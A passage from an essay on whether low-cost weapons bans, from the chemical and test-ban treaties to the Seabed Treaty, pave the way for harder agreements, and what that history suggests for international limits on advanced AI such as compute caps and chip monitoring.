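| Use in war | Left to the 1925 protocol | Banned in the treaty itself |
| Declarations | None in the treaty; members later agreed to exchange some information each year | Stockpiles, weapons factories and many civilian plants |
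| Routine inspection | None | Weapons stores, destruction sites and civilian plants |
| Inspection on suspicion | Complaint to the Security Council, where one permanent member can block action | Any member can demand one; stopping it takes three quarters of a 41-member council |
| Staff | A UN support unit of about four people | An organisation of about 500 |

Inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Three lists, called schedules, group chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Nerve agents and mustard gas are in the first schedule, and members may make only small amounts for purposes such as testing protective equipment. Plants that handle chemicals in the other schedules must report their production above certain quantities and admit inspectors, who check that each plant matches its declaration.

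A member that suspects a secret programme can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host must let inspectors into the suspected site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and admit inspectors only to rooms that the inspectors pick at random, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to settle the concern in other ways. This procedure, called managed access, is a negotiated answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors may learn more than the host can safely reveal. The United States and Britain had themselves retreated from unrestricted access once the Soviet Union accepted it. No member had used the procedure by 2025, so nobody knows how it would work against a determined cheat.

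Routine inspection of declared stocks has a much better record. Eight members declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and inspectors confirmed that they had destroyed all of it by July 2023. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and finished in 2017, and the United States held nearly 28,000. Both missed the convention's final deadline of 2012. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars on destruction, but by then it was giving up little military strength.

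Some members kept or used weapons they had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. Ford recounts that American reports in 2003 and 2005 described Russia's declarations as incomplete. In 2018 Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in an attempted assassination in England that killed a bystander. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the 2024 death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). Russia could destroy thousands of tonnes of battlefield weapons with little military loss, but it still had a use for the few grams of poison needed to kill an individual.

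### Whether the chemical treaty helped the biological one

Once governments had accepted inspectors in chemical plants, some tried to bring the same system to biology. From 1995 members of the biological convention negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations, laboratory visits, investigations of suspected cheating and a permanent organisation. Much of the draft followed the chemical treaty. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. According to The Trench (2022), the talks halted in August without an agreed text, and later attempts to restart them failed.

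Negotiators working on biological weapons lacked some of the advantages that had helped the chemical treaty. American drug companies opposed inspections, whereas chemical companies had helped to design them. Biological weapons were also harder to detect. A chemical arsenal consists of tonnes of material that inspectors can find and weigh, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial and sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. The chemical treaty provided a model text and experienced officials, but neither gave a government reason to drop its objections if it doubted that the same method would work for biology.

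In 2022 members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group, with compliance as one of its seven topics. The group operates by consensus, so any country can block its report. In August 2025 delegates received the first single text covering all the topics. They met again in February 2026 and made "modest progress", according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

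The next session, in August 2026, showed how tentative the agreement was. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates refusing on the opening day to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. By the end of the week, the secretariat calculated that they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, but countries can withdraw their consent to any part if the whole report fails. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, while Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to legally binding measures on verification, the point on which the 2001 talks had collapsed. Governments also disagreed about economic sanctions and export controls.

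The chemical treaty still has some influence on these talks. India took some of the wording for its proposed compromise on trade restrictions from the 1993 convention. But the draft would not give the biological treaty an inspectorate. It would create one body for scientific advice and another to help countries with peaceful biology, and leave verification to a further working group.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the convention's members will review the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that the whole process could implode if they failed. Some delegates already wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the 1925 protocol an obvious candidate.

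## When a cheap ban takes the place of a costly one

France feared that a separate treaty on biological weapons would delay a harder one on chemical weapons. Any ban on a low-value technology similarly risks taking the place of a ban on a more valuable one.

As with the stepping-stone claim, small changes in the odds matter. Suppose a ban on a valuable weapon is worth 100 units and has a 20 per cent chance of happening within twenty years, while a ban on a useless weapon is worth 1 unit. The smaller ban is worth 3 units in total if it raises the chance of the larger one to 22 per cent, but it causes a net loss of 1 unit if it lowers that chance to 18 per cent.

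A small ban could make a larger one less likely by ending the harm that people were protesting about while leaving most of the weapons programme in place. Governments that oppose a strong agreement could offer a weak one to avoid the embarrassment of refusing outright. Negotiating a minor treaty also uses up some of diplomats' limited time and political capital.

### Deflective cooperation

The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla found evidence of the second, deliberate deflection, in British, American, French and Mexican archives on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. From 1968 a coalition of mostly non-aligned states, most prominently Sweden and Mexico, pressed for bans on napalm, landmines, cluster bombs and high-velocity bullets. Neither superpower wanted to give up useful weapons, but publicly opposing a humanitarian proposal would have been embarrassing. In 1972 the UN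 General Assembly adopted a Swedish-led resolution on the subject by 81 votes to 3, and the major Western powers abstained rather than vote against it.

Mantilla calls the Western governments' response to the proposed weapons bans deflective cooperation, in which governments that dislike a proposal join the negotiations and steer them towards something harmless. Western governments first got the weapons talks separated from a large conference on the laws of war, which could adopt rules by a two-thirds majority. The talks were held as expert meetings in Lucerne in 1974 and Lugano in 1976, which had no power to decide anything. About 45 delegations attended them, compared with 125 at the main conference. British officials privately preferred the smaller cities because Sweden's negotiator, Hans Blix, would find it harder to gather support there than in Geneva. From late 1974, Soviet and American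 delegates also coordinated their tactics against the bans.

By 1975 the sceptical governments needed something to offer, so Britain drafted rules on the use of mines. Western delegations also took up the Swiss proposal that became the ban on glass fragments. Reportedly no state had such weapons, so supporting the ban let these governments look cooperative without giving anything up. In 1977 a British defence official wrote that the ideal would be "to be thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to help while preventing real progress.

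These documents are good evidence of what the sceptics intended, but they cannot show that a stronger treaty would otherwise have followed. The coalition did not always have the votes. In 1977 Mexico's proposal for a permanent commission to review weapons won by 59 to 32, just short of the two thirds it needed. Even if the coalition had forced through a ban on landmines, the main military powers would probably have stayed out, as several stayed out of the Ottawa Convention. But a ban twenty years before that convention might still have saved lives.

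Mantilla thinks the 1980 convention has some substance. Mexico secured conferences at which members could review and extend it, and states later used one of them to ban blinding lasers. But the sceptics had also established an informal practice of deciding by consensus, which blocked a mine ban under the convention.

### Myrdal and the Seabed Treaty

Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers regularly agreed on minor measures to appear active while they continued to arm. Many of these measures banned things that neither side planned to do.

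The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is a narrow ban that took the place of a broader one. Its members promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The nuclear weapons that mattered at sea were on submarines, which the treaty does not restrict. The Soviet Union had first proposed banning all military use of the seabed, but the United States objected, partly because it had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines.

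The Seabed Treaty may have had some value, since military planners had considered putting missiles on the sea floor and might have returned to the idea. But negotiating it took up much of the Geneva conference's time in 1969 and 1970, when many delegations wanted to discuss a complete ban on nuclear tests. The superpowers opened the SALT talks in the same period, so they could manage more than one negotiation. Their unwillingness to stop testing was a bigger obstacle to a test ban than the lack of time.

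### What the 1963 test ban left out

Nuclear testing is a better case for studying substitution, because governments had seriously considered the stronger ban before they adopted the weaker one. In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped all tests while they negotiated a treaty. McDonnell describes how domestic pressure to resume testing and doubts about verification hampered the talks. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

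Inspection remained the main obstacle to a full test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had offered two or three. That summer the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

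The table shows the usual counts of tests by the two superpowers. It omits 1963, when the treaty took effect, and the joint American and British tests in Nevada.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1962 | 268 | 218 | 486 |
| 1964–1973 | 389 | 174 | 563 |
| 1974–1983 | 184 | 236 | 420 |
| 1984–1992 | 110 | 84 | 194 |

The superpowers carried out 16 per cent more tests in the decade after the treaty than in the decade before it. However, the earlier decade included the moratorium, and outside it they had tested more often than they did after the treaty. Underground tests were also smaller on average. The treaty therefore did not speed up testing, but the superpowers conducted more than two thirds of their tests after it.

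The 1963 test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout had been a major cause of the protest movement. Parents worried about radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, credits such protests with bringing about the ban.

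The movement shrank after the treaty. The historian Paul Boyer reported that 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent in 1964. The treaty was probably one reason, because it ended the most visible harm from testing. But the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis had also reduced fear of war, and many activists soon turned to Vietnam. We can't tell from the polls how much of the decline the treaty caused.

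### The price of Senate approval

President John F. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and senators would listen to the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions, known as safeguards. They wanted an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better ways of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy promised all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

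Kennedy's first two promises protected the work that a complete ban would have ended. In 1978, when President Jimmy Carter was negotiating such a ban with Britain and the Soviet Union, the directors of the two main weapons laboratories met with him to argue against it. The talks ended without a treaty in 1980. The laboratories were already powerful before 1963 and would probably have objected anyway, but the promises gave them a formal claim to continue testing.

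The fourth promise may have helped a complete ban by supporting research on how to tell explosions from earthquakes. The US government had begun this research in 1959, though, so the treaty only helped to sustain it.

The three governments also probably did not give up a better agreement in 1963. A complete ban would have needed a compromise on inspections and the votes of senators who wanted four safeguards before they would accept even a partial ban. The treaty more likely did harm later, by reducing the pressure for a complete ban over the following decade.

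### The case for a first step

In a televised address on 26 July 1963, Kennedy called the treaty "an important first step" and acknowledged that it would not reduce stockpiles or stop weapons production.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the events of that year as an experiment in the kind of reciprocal concessions Osgood had recommended. *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) begins with a speech on 10 June in which Kennedy spoke respectfully of the Soviet people and announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and a few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments then agreed on a direct communications link and signed the test ban. In October Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union, and both countries supported a UN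 resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

Etzioni acknowledged that most of these steps involved little military sacrifice. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground. In Kydd's terms, a government with hostile intentions could have made the same offer. The Cuban crisis had also given both leaders reasons to improve relations, and Etzioni had no case without Kennedy's concessions for comparison. By late autumn the exchange was already slowing.

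Progress on testing itself was much slower. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit still allowed most of the tests they wanted. The United States did not ratify the agreement until 1990, mainly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

A joint experiment in 1988 helped resolve these doubts. On 17 August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Americans placed a cable in a hole near each bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it did so showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides also recorded the tests with seismometers and could compare the seismic readings with those from the cable. In 1990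 the two governments signed new verification rules, and the Senate approved the 1974 treaty without opposition.

This did carry over from one limit on testing to another, but only part of it was useful for a complete ban. A cable next to the bomb helps only when a government announces its test and invites foreigners to measure it. The seismic readings were more widely useful because they helped analysts judge distant explosions. Scientists from the two weapons programmes also got to know one another, and some later worked together to secure nuclear material in Russia.

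Supporters of a complete ban also tried to amend the 1963 treaty. Any third of its members could demand a conference to amend it, and at one in January 1991 non-nuclear states proposed extending the ban to underground tests. An amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and one of them, the United States, opposed the proposal. The conference voted 74 to 2 to continue consultations, but members never adopted the amendment.

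### The treaty of 1996

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. The Cold War was over, protests in Kazakhstan had helped to close the Semipalatinsk site, and the US Congress had imposed a moratorium. Both countries also had data from hundreds of underground explosions, which helped them maintain their weapons without new tests. By allowing some 1,200 more tests underground, the 1963 treaty had helped to reduce what the superpowers would give up under a complete ban.

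India, which had carried out only one test, blocked consensus on the treaty in Geneva. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Two weeks later President Bill Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the earlier ban, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Clinton also copied Kennedy's method of winning support. He promised well-funded laboratories and a large programme to maintain the weapons without explosions, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

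The treaty is still not in force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and AP reported in August 2026 that nine of them had not ratified it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, explains the revocation as an attempt to match the American position. It also reports that more than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 planned monitoring facilities are operating, so governments have already built most of the system for verifying the ban.

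Governments have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, argued that the absence of tests strengthens the norm against using nuclear weapons, because armies regularly test weapons they expect to use. But the restraint is less secure than it looks. AP reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny.

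Supporters of the stepping-stone claim can point out that a partial ban eventually led to a nearly complete halt in testing. Critics can reply that this took 33 years, and that political change and accumulated test data explain the timing better than the 1963 treaty does. The joint experiment and the amendment conference show that the first agreement and its successors were of some use, but neither appears to have been decisive.

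### Whether small measures reduce support for large ones

Researchers have tested substitution more directly with individuals, mostly on environmental questions. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on whether a minor energy measure reduces support for a carbon tax. The minor measure was a "nudge" that automatically enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan they could leave, and the tax was $40 per ton of carbon.

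In the first experiment, 201 Americans recruited online imagined they were policymakers. Half could choose only whether to introduce the tax, and 70 per cent did. The others could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55 per cent chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. When the experiment was repeated with more people, the drop was smaller, from 72 to 63 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

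Another experiment, with 802 people, tested whether any small measure would have this effect. Support for the tax fell from 45 to 26 per cent when respondents could choose the green energy nudge, but stayed at 44 per cent when the nudge concerned retirement savings. This suggests that a small measure displaces a large one only if people see both as answers to the same problem. By analogy, a weak rule on mines might reduce demand for a mine ban, but a ban on glass fragments would not.

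The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school. Of those who considered the carbon tax first, 76 per cent supported it, compared with only 59 per cent of those who considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think the nudge gives people false hope of solving the problem without much sacrifice. In their last experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when people considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. But when the researchers told people the nudge would have only a small effect, support for the tax was 72 per cent, and the nudge remained popular.

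These were hypothetical choices in surveys. Sunstein (2023) argues that no empirical evidence supports the idea that measures aimed at individuals make systemic reform less likely. The surveys are some evidence for that idea, but they can't show that any legislature rejected a tax because it had adopted a nudge. *Costly Distractions*, a later paper by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, proposes that the two kinds of measure compete for limited public attention, which would explain why they can displace each other even when governments could adopt both.

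Studies of what people do after a first environmental act find much less displacement. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies and unpublished data. A first act slightly increased people's intention to do another (by 0.17 standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small), but had almost no effect on what they did (−0.03) or on their support for environmental policies (−0.01).

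Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray*, updated this work with 38 studies of 26,613 people. They estimated an effect of 0.15 on intentions and 0.01 on behaviour. Plausible values for behaviour ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. One good deed therefore usually neither leads to another nor prevents it. It was more likely to encourage another when people chose freely and were told why the act mattered.

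Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein offered people the small measure while they were deciding on the large one, and found that support for the large one fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Most spillover studies instead measure what people do after they have acted. If treaties work in a similar way, the risk that a weak proposal will replace a strong one is greatest when both are under discussion at the same time, as they were in Geneva in the 1970s.

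### When substitution is likelier than build-up

A weak agreement can displace a strong one only if governments might otherwise have reached the strong one. The Biological Weapons Convention probably displaced little in 1972, because a stronger agreement was unlikely. A weak offer is more dangerous when a strong proposal already has wide support and its opponents are looking for a way to avoid it.

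Public pressure is more likely to fall when the first measure removes the harm people notice but leaves its source. The 1963 treaty did this by moving explosions underground, but the first cuts in CFCs did not, because the ozone hole still appeared each spring and scientists kept reporting on it. Telling people how little a measure achieves may help keep up the pressure, as the last nudge experiment suggests. But Americans' concern about nuclear war fell even though Kennedy had told them plainly what the test ban would not do.

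The rules for extending a ban later also matter. In 1963 governments promised further talks on testing without setting a date, and each of the three original parties could veto an amendment. The Montreal Protocol avoided both problems with regular scientific reviews and majority voting.

A first agreement can help either supporters or opponents of further limits in the next negotiation. The market for CFC substitutes helped supporters of tighter limits, while Kennedy's promises to the weapons laboratories helped opponents of a complete test ban.

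## Whether the earlier cases say anything about advanced AI

People who think the history of easy bans has no bearing on advanced AI usually rely on some or all of five premises:

1. Advanced AI is very valuable, both militarily and commercially, and is becoming more so.
2. The same systems have many civilian uses.
3. Private companies develop them.
4. Governments have not agreed on what a ban would forbid.
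5. Inspectors would have only weak means of checking compliance.

Together, the premises make past easy bans a poor guide to how governments will treat AI, but each premise affects only some of the ways one ban could make another easier.

| Premise | Carry-over it would block or weaken | Carry-over it would leave intact |
|---|---|---|
| High and rising value | Trust, taboos | Institutions, inspection |
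| Many civilian uses | Taboos, inspection | Trust, institutions |
| Private developers | Trust, institutions | Inspection, taboos |
| No agreed definition | Taboos, inspection | Trust, institutions |
| Weak inspection | Inspection, trust | Institutions, taboos |

### How much value matters

A rival that expects an enormous gain will readily make a small concession to appear trustworthy. If advanced AI could decide which country dominates the others, a government's agreement to a rule on how uncrewed ships should pass one another would reveal almost nothing about its intentions. Taboos are also less effective against valuable technologies. Britain and France, for example, gave up mines but kept nuclear weapons. But a seal on a rack of computer chips works equally well whatever the chips are worth.

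Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. They count instability as horrible, along with cruelty and harm to civilians. They consider military value the most important factor, but think states can sometimes give up a useful weapon. For example, fear of an expensive arms race was a main reason for the Washington Naval Treaty. By this definition, AI might count as horrible even if nobody associates it with a particular injury.

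AI could also endanger the country that builds it, which would make it less valuable to that country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a formal model in which self-interest can lead rival powers to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It finds that the conditions for such a moratorium currently look limited but may be starting to change.

A simpler, invented example shows how the risk of disaster affects the incentive to cheat on a halt. Two states can race for a prize worth 100 units, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each loses 600 units. A race between them is then worth 50 − 600p to each state and a joint halt is worth 0, so both prefer the halt once p exceeds about 8 per cent. But a state that races while the other halts is sure to win the prize, so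 cheating is worth 100 − 600p and is better than halting until p reaches about 17 per cent.

Between 8 and 17 per cent, the two states face a prisoners' dilemma like the one in the tariff model. Above 17 per cent, each would keep to the halt if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to. Weber's groups faced a similar problem, and shared knowledge of earlier success helped some of them. Early agreements might therefore help most if governments come to believe AI is very dangerous. If they think the danger is small, neither state will want a halt, so carry-over can't help.

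### How often people have held back

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that states didn't build. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

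Critics object that many of these technologies were expensive or worked badly. Nuclear-powered aircraft were heavy and dangerous, and long-range missiles could do the same job. The United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but then found that communications satellites worked better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, though poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

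Maas accepts that cost and poor prospects explain some cases, but warns against assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The nuclear programmes are his best evidence, because nuclear weapons do work. But some of the governments that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea's and Taiwan's, depended on American protection and were under American pressure. Nobody could offer the United States or China similar protection in return for giving up advanced AI.

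Katja Grace, an AI researcher, made a related argument in her essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). She pointed to valuable technologies that people have slowed or barely pursued, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and genetic modification of people. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacterium kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

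Her cases are counterexamples to the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful technology. But most of them involved national regulators or shared moral objections, and no country expected a rival's vaccine or cloned child to threaten its security. Genetic enhancement would also take a generation to produce benefits, while AI companies can sell each new model within months. Maas makes a similar concession. He thinks restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions weak or absent for AI.

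Neither collection tests the stepping-stone claim. In most of the cases, a government or an industry made its own decision without first agreeing to give up something easier. The cases show that people can give up valuable technologies, but not that giving up low-value ones first makes it easier.

### Civilian uses and private developers

Civilian uses make a taboo hard to establish, because people are unlikely to feel horror at something they use for homework. They also complicate inspection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos, which are large and have one purpose, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and places AI between them. The data centres where companies train large models are big industrial sites, but the same chips may also serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

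The chemical treaty shows that inspectors can work in a civilian industry, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the treaty's controls on ingredients as a good model for controls on chips. But chemical companies lost little by helping because they earned little from weapons, whereas AI companies would have to limit their main product. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI.

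Private ownership also means that trust between governments is not enough, and that forums built for states leave out the developers. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) propose a standing forum where laboratories, governments and weapons experts could agree on restraint before armies adopt a technology. More than 100 people attended its first conference, in California in April 2026, and the organisers plan another for April 2027. The forum deals only with AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons, so companies could support it without slowing their general research.

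Shaw and his co-authors also provide evidence that older institutions do not easily expand to cover AI. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft final document and still failed to reach consensus. The ozone treaty could expand to cover HFCs because they came from an industry it already regulated, whereas the nuclear treaty does not regulate AI companies.

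### What a ban would forbid

In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They argued that its organisers had copied earlier successes too closely. A blinding laser is a particular device that causes an obvious injury, whereas autonomy is a function that an army can add to many weapons. They recommended emphasising the moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill, which would remain even if better software overcame the legal objection that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians.

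The same difficulty is greater for advanced AI in general. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. They point out that states restricted particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, without banning chemistry. States can also limit something visible instead of the thing that worries them. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. Similarly, states could ban all small armed drones without determining which ones used AI.

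For the most capable AI, the usual visible substitute is the amount of computation used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The limit is precise, but training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times that amount. The treaty would therefore require companies to substantially change what they were doing when it was drafted.

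Such a limit also goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after three years a developer could stay within the limit and build a system that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research, which would be harder to monitor than chips. Missile counting rules needed no such correction, because warheads did not become more destructive unless someone altered them.

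### What inspectors could see

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and limit, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. Lamberth and Scharre raise the related problem that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left.

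People who think inspection is possible usually want to monitor the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an analysis of nuclear verification by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that the problems of verification for AI might be manageable if governments focused on hardware and prepared methods in advance. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

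Controlling chips helps much less once a dangerous model exists, because running it may take only a few. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, might occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifying their deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors could confirm that Russia had burned or neutralised its declared nerve agent, but not that a company had erased every copy of a model. Governments would therefore have to agree on limits before anyone trained such a model, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with weapons that states had held for decades.

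Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records of chip use might reveal how quickly a country can train models or which sites support its armed forces, and AI could later extract more secrets from the same records. A government that fears this will release less data, opponents of the treaty will point to the remaining doubt, and the other side will demand more access. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, made harder because neither side knows what future software will be able to infer. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, but admits that nobody has shown they would work against a hostile state.

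### Where negotiators should begin

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and develop monitoring devices now, at relatively small cost. He argues that slowing AI requires much the same equipment and records as halting it, and that waiting could make a halt impossible because nobody will know in advance when it is too late. His case does not depend on small agreements building trust.

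Scher and colleagues also describe a path from easy steps to the full treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; begin tracking chips and sharing information |
| 2 | Exchange confidential reports each year on the most consequential systems; give notice of large training runs |
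| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and research; test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect |

Two later stages cover research on safety and the eventual creation of superintelligence. The path has no dates, although Watson's work suggests that fixed dates for raising the stakes can matter. It also goes from giving notice of large training runs to banning them, with little in between. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, gradual increases worked better than a jump. A temporary cap somewhat above existing models might provide a middle step, but a cap that allowed further progress might come too late.

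Other writers favour starting where rivals' interests overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends sustained dialogue on shared concerns, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui and McGurk, 2025) describes joint research on verification as comparatively suitable for rivals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also supports incremental steps, but notes that nuclear institutions developed over decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests an early ban on putting data centres in submarines or bunkers. That ban would require giving up little today and could make later cheating easier to detect, so it is more clearly connected to a demanding agreement than most easy measures are.

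Daley's test case is a more demanding first step, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body check the records. The agreement would not limit what either country could build, but each would give up some secrecy, so it would be better evidence of good faith than a statement of principles. Daley adds that a country expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

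*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes limits for a fixed period. After that period, an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A fixed term might make the sacrifice easier to accept. But the proposal relies mainly on great powers' concern for their reputations to make them comply, and that concern did not keep five European countries in the mine treaty.

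Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They expect China to sign and cheat, as Germany did after the Versailles Treaty, while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also cite a case in which early cooperation did harm. The Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s gave countries nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. They think the United States should instead deny China advanced chips.

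Lamberth and Scharre's historical cases are selective, with little on agreements that inspectors successfully monitored, such as START. Denying chips to China also requires governments to know who buys them and where they go, which is much of what a treaty would need. Lamberth and Scharre recommend both small cooperative agreements and limits on China's ability to make advanced chips. The limits could preserve a means of control but might also convince China that later proposals were meant to keep it behind.

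### What could transfer

Inspection methods are the best candidates for carrying over from earlier agreements to advanced AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, its protection for satellite monitoring from the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and some of its confidentiality rules from nuclear safeguards. These treaties limited weapons of real value or provided for inspections of important industries, whereas a ban on glass fragments has no such procedures to copy.

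Copying a clause does not guarantee that it will work. Under the chemical treaty, a large majority must vote to stop a challenge inspection, but the AI draft requires consensus to approve one. Its council begins with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that even the chemical treaty's procedure is untested.

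Negotiating channels could also carry over to AI, especially those between technical experts. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the 1996 test ban. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI on a much shorter schedule. In earlier work on nuclear arms control, Maas also found that organised groups of experts can help bring about agreements.

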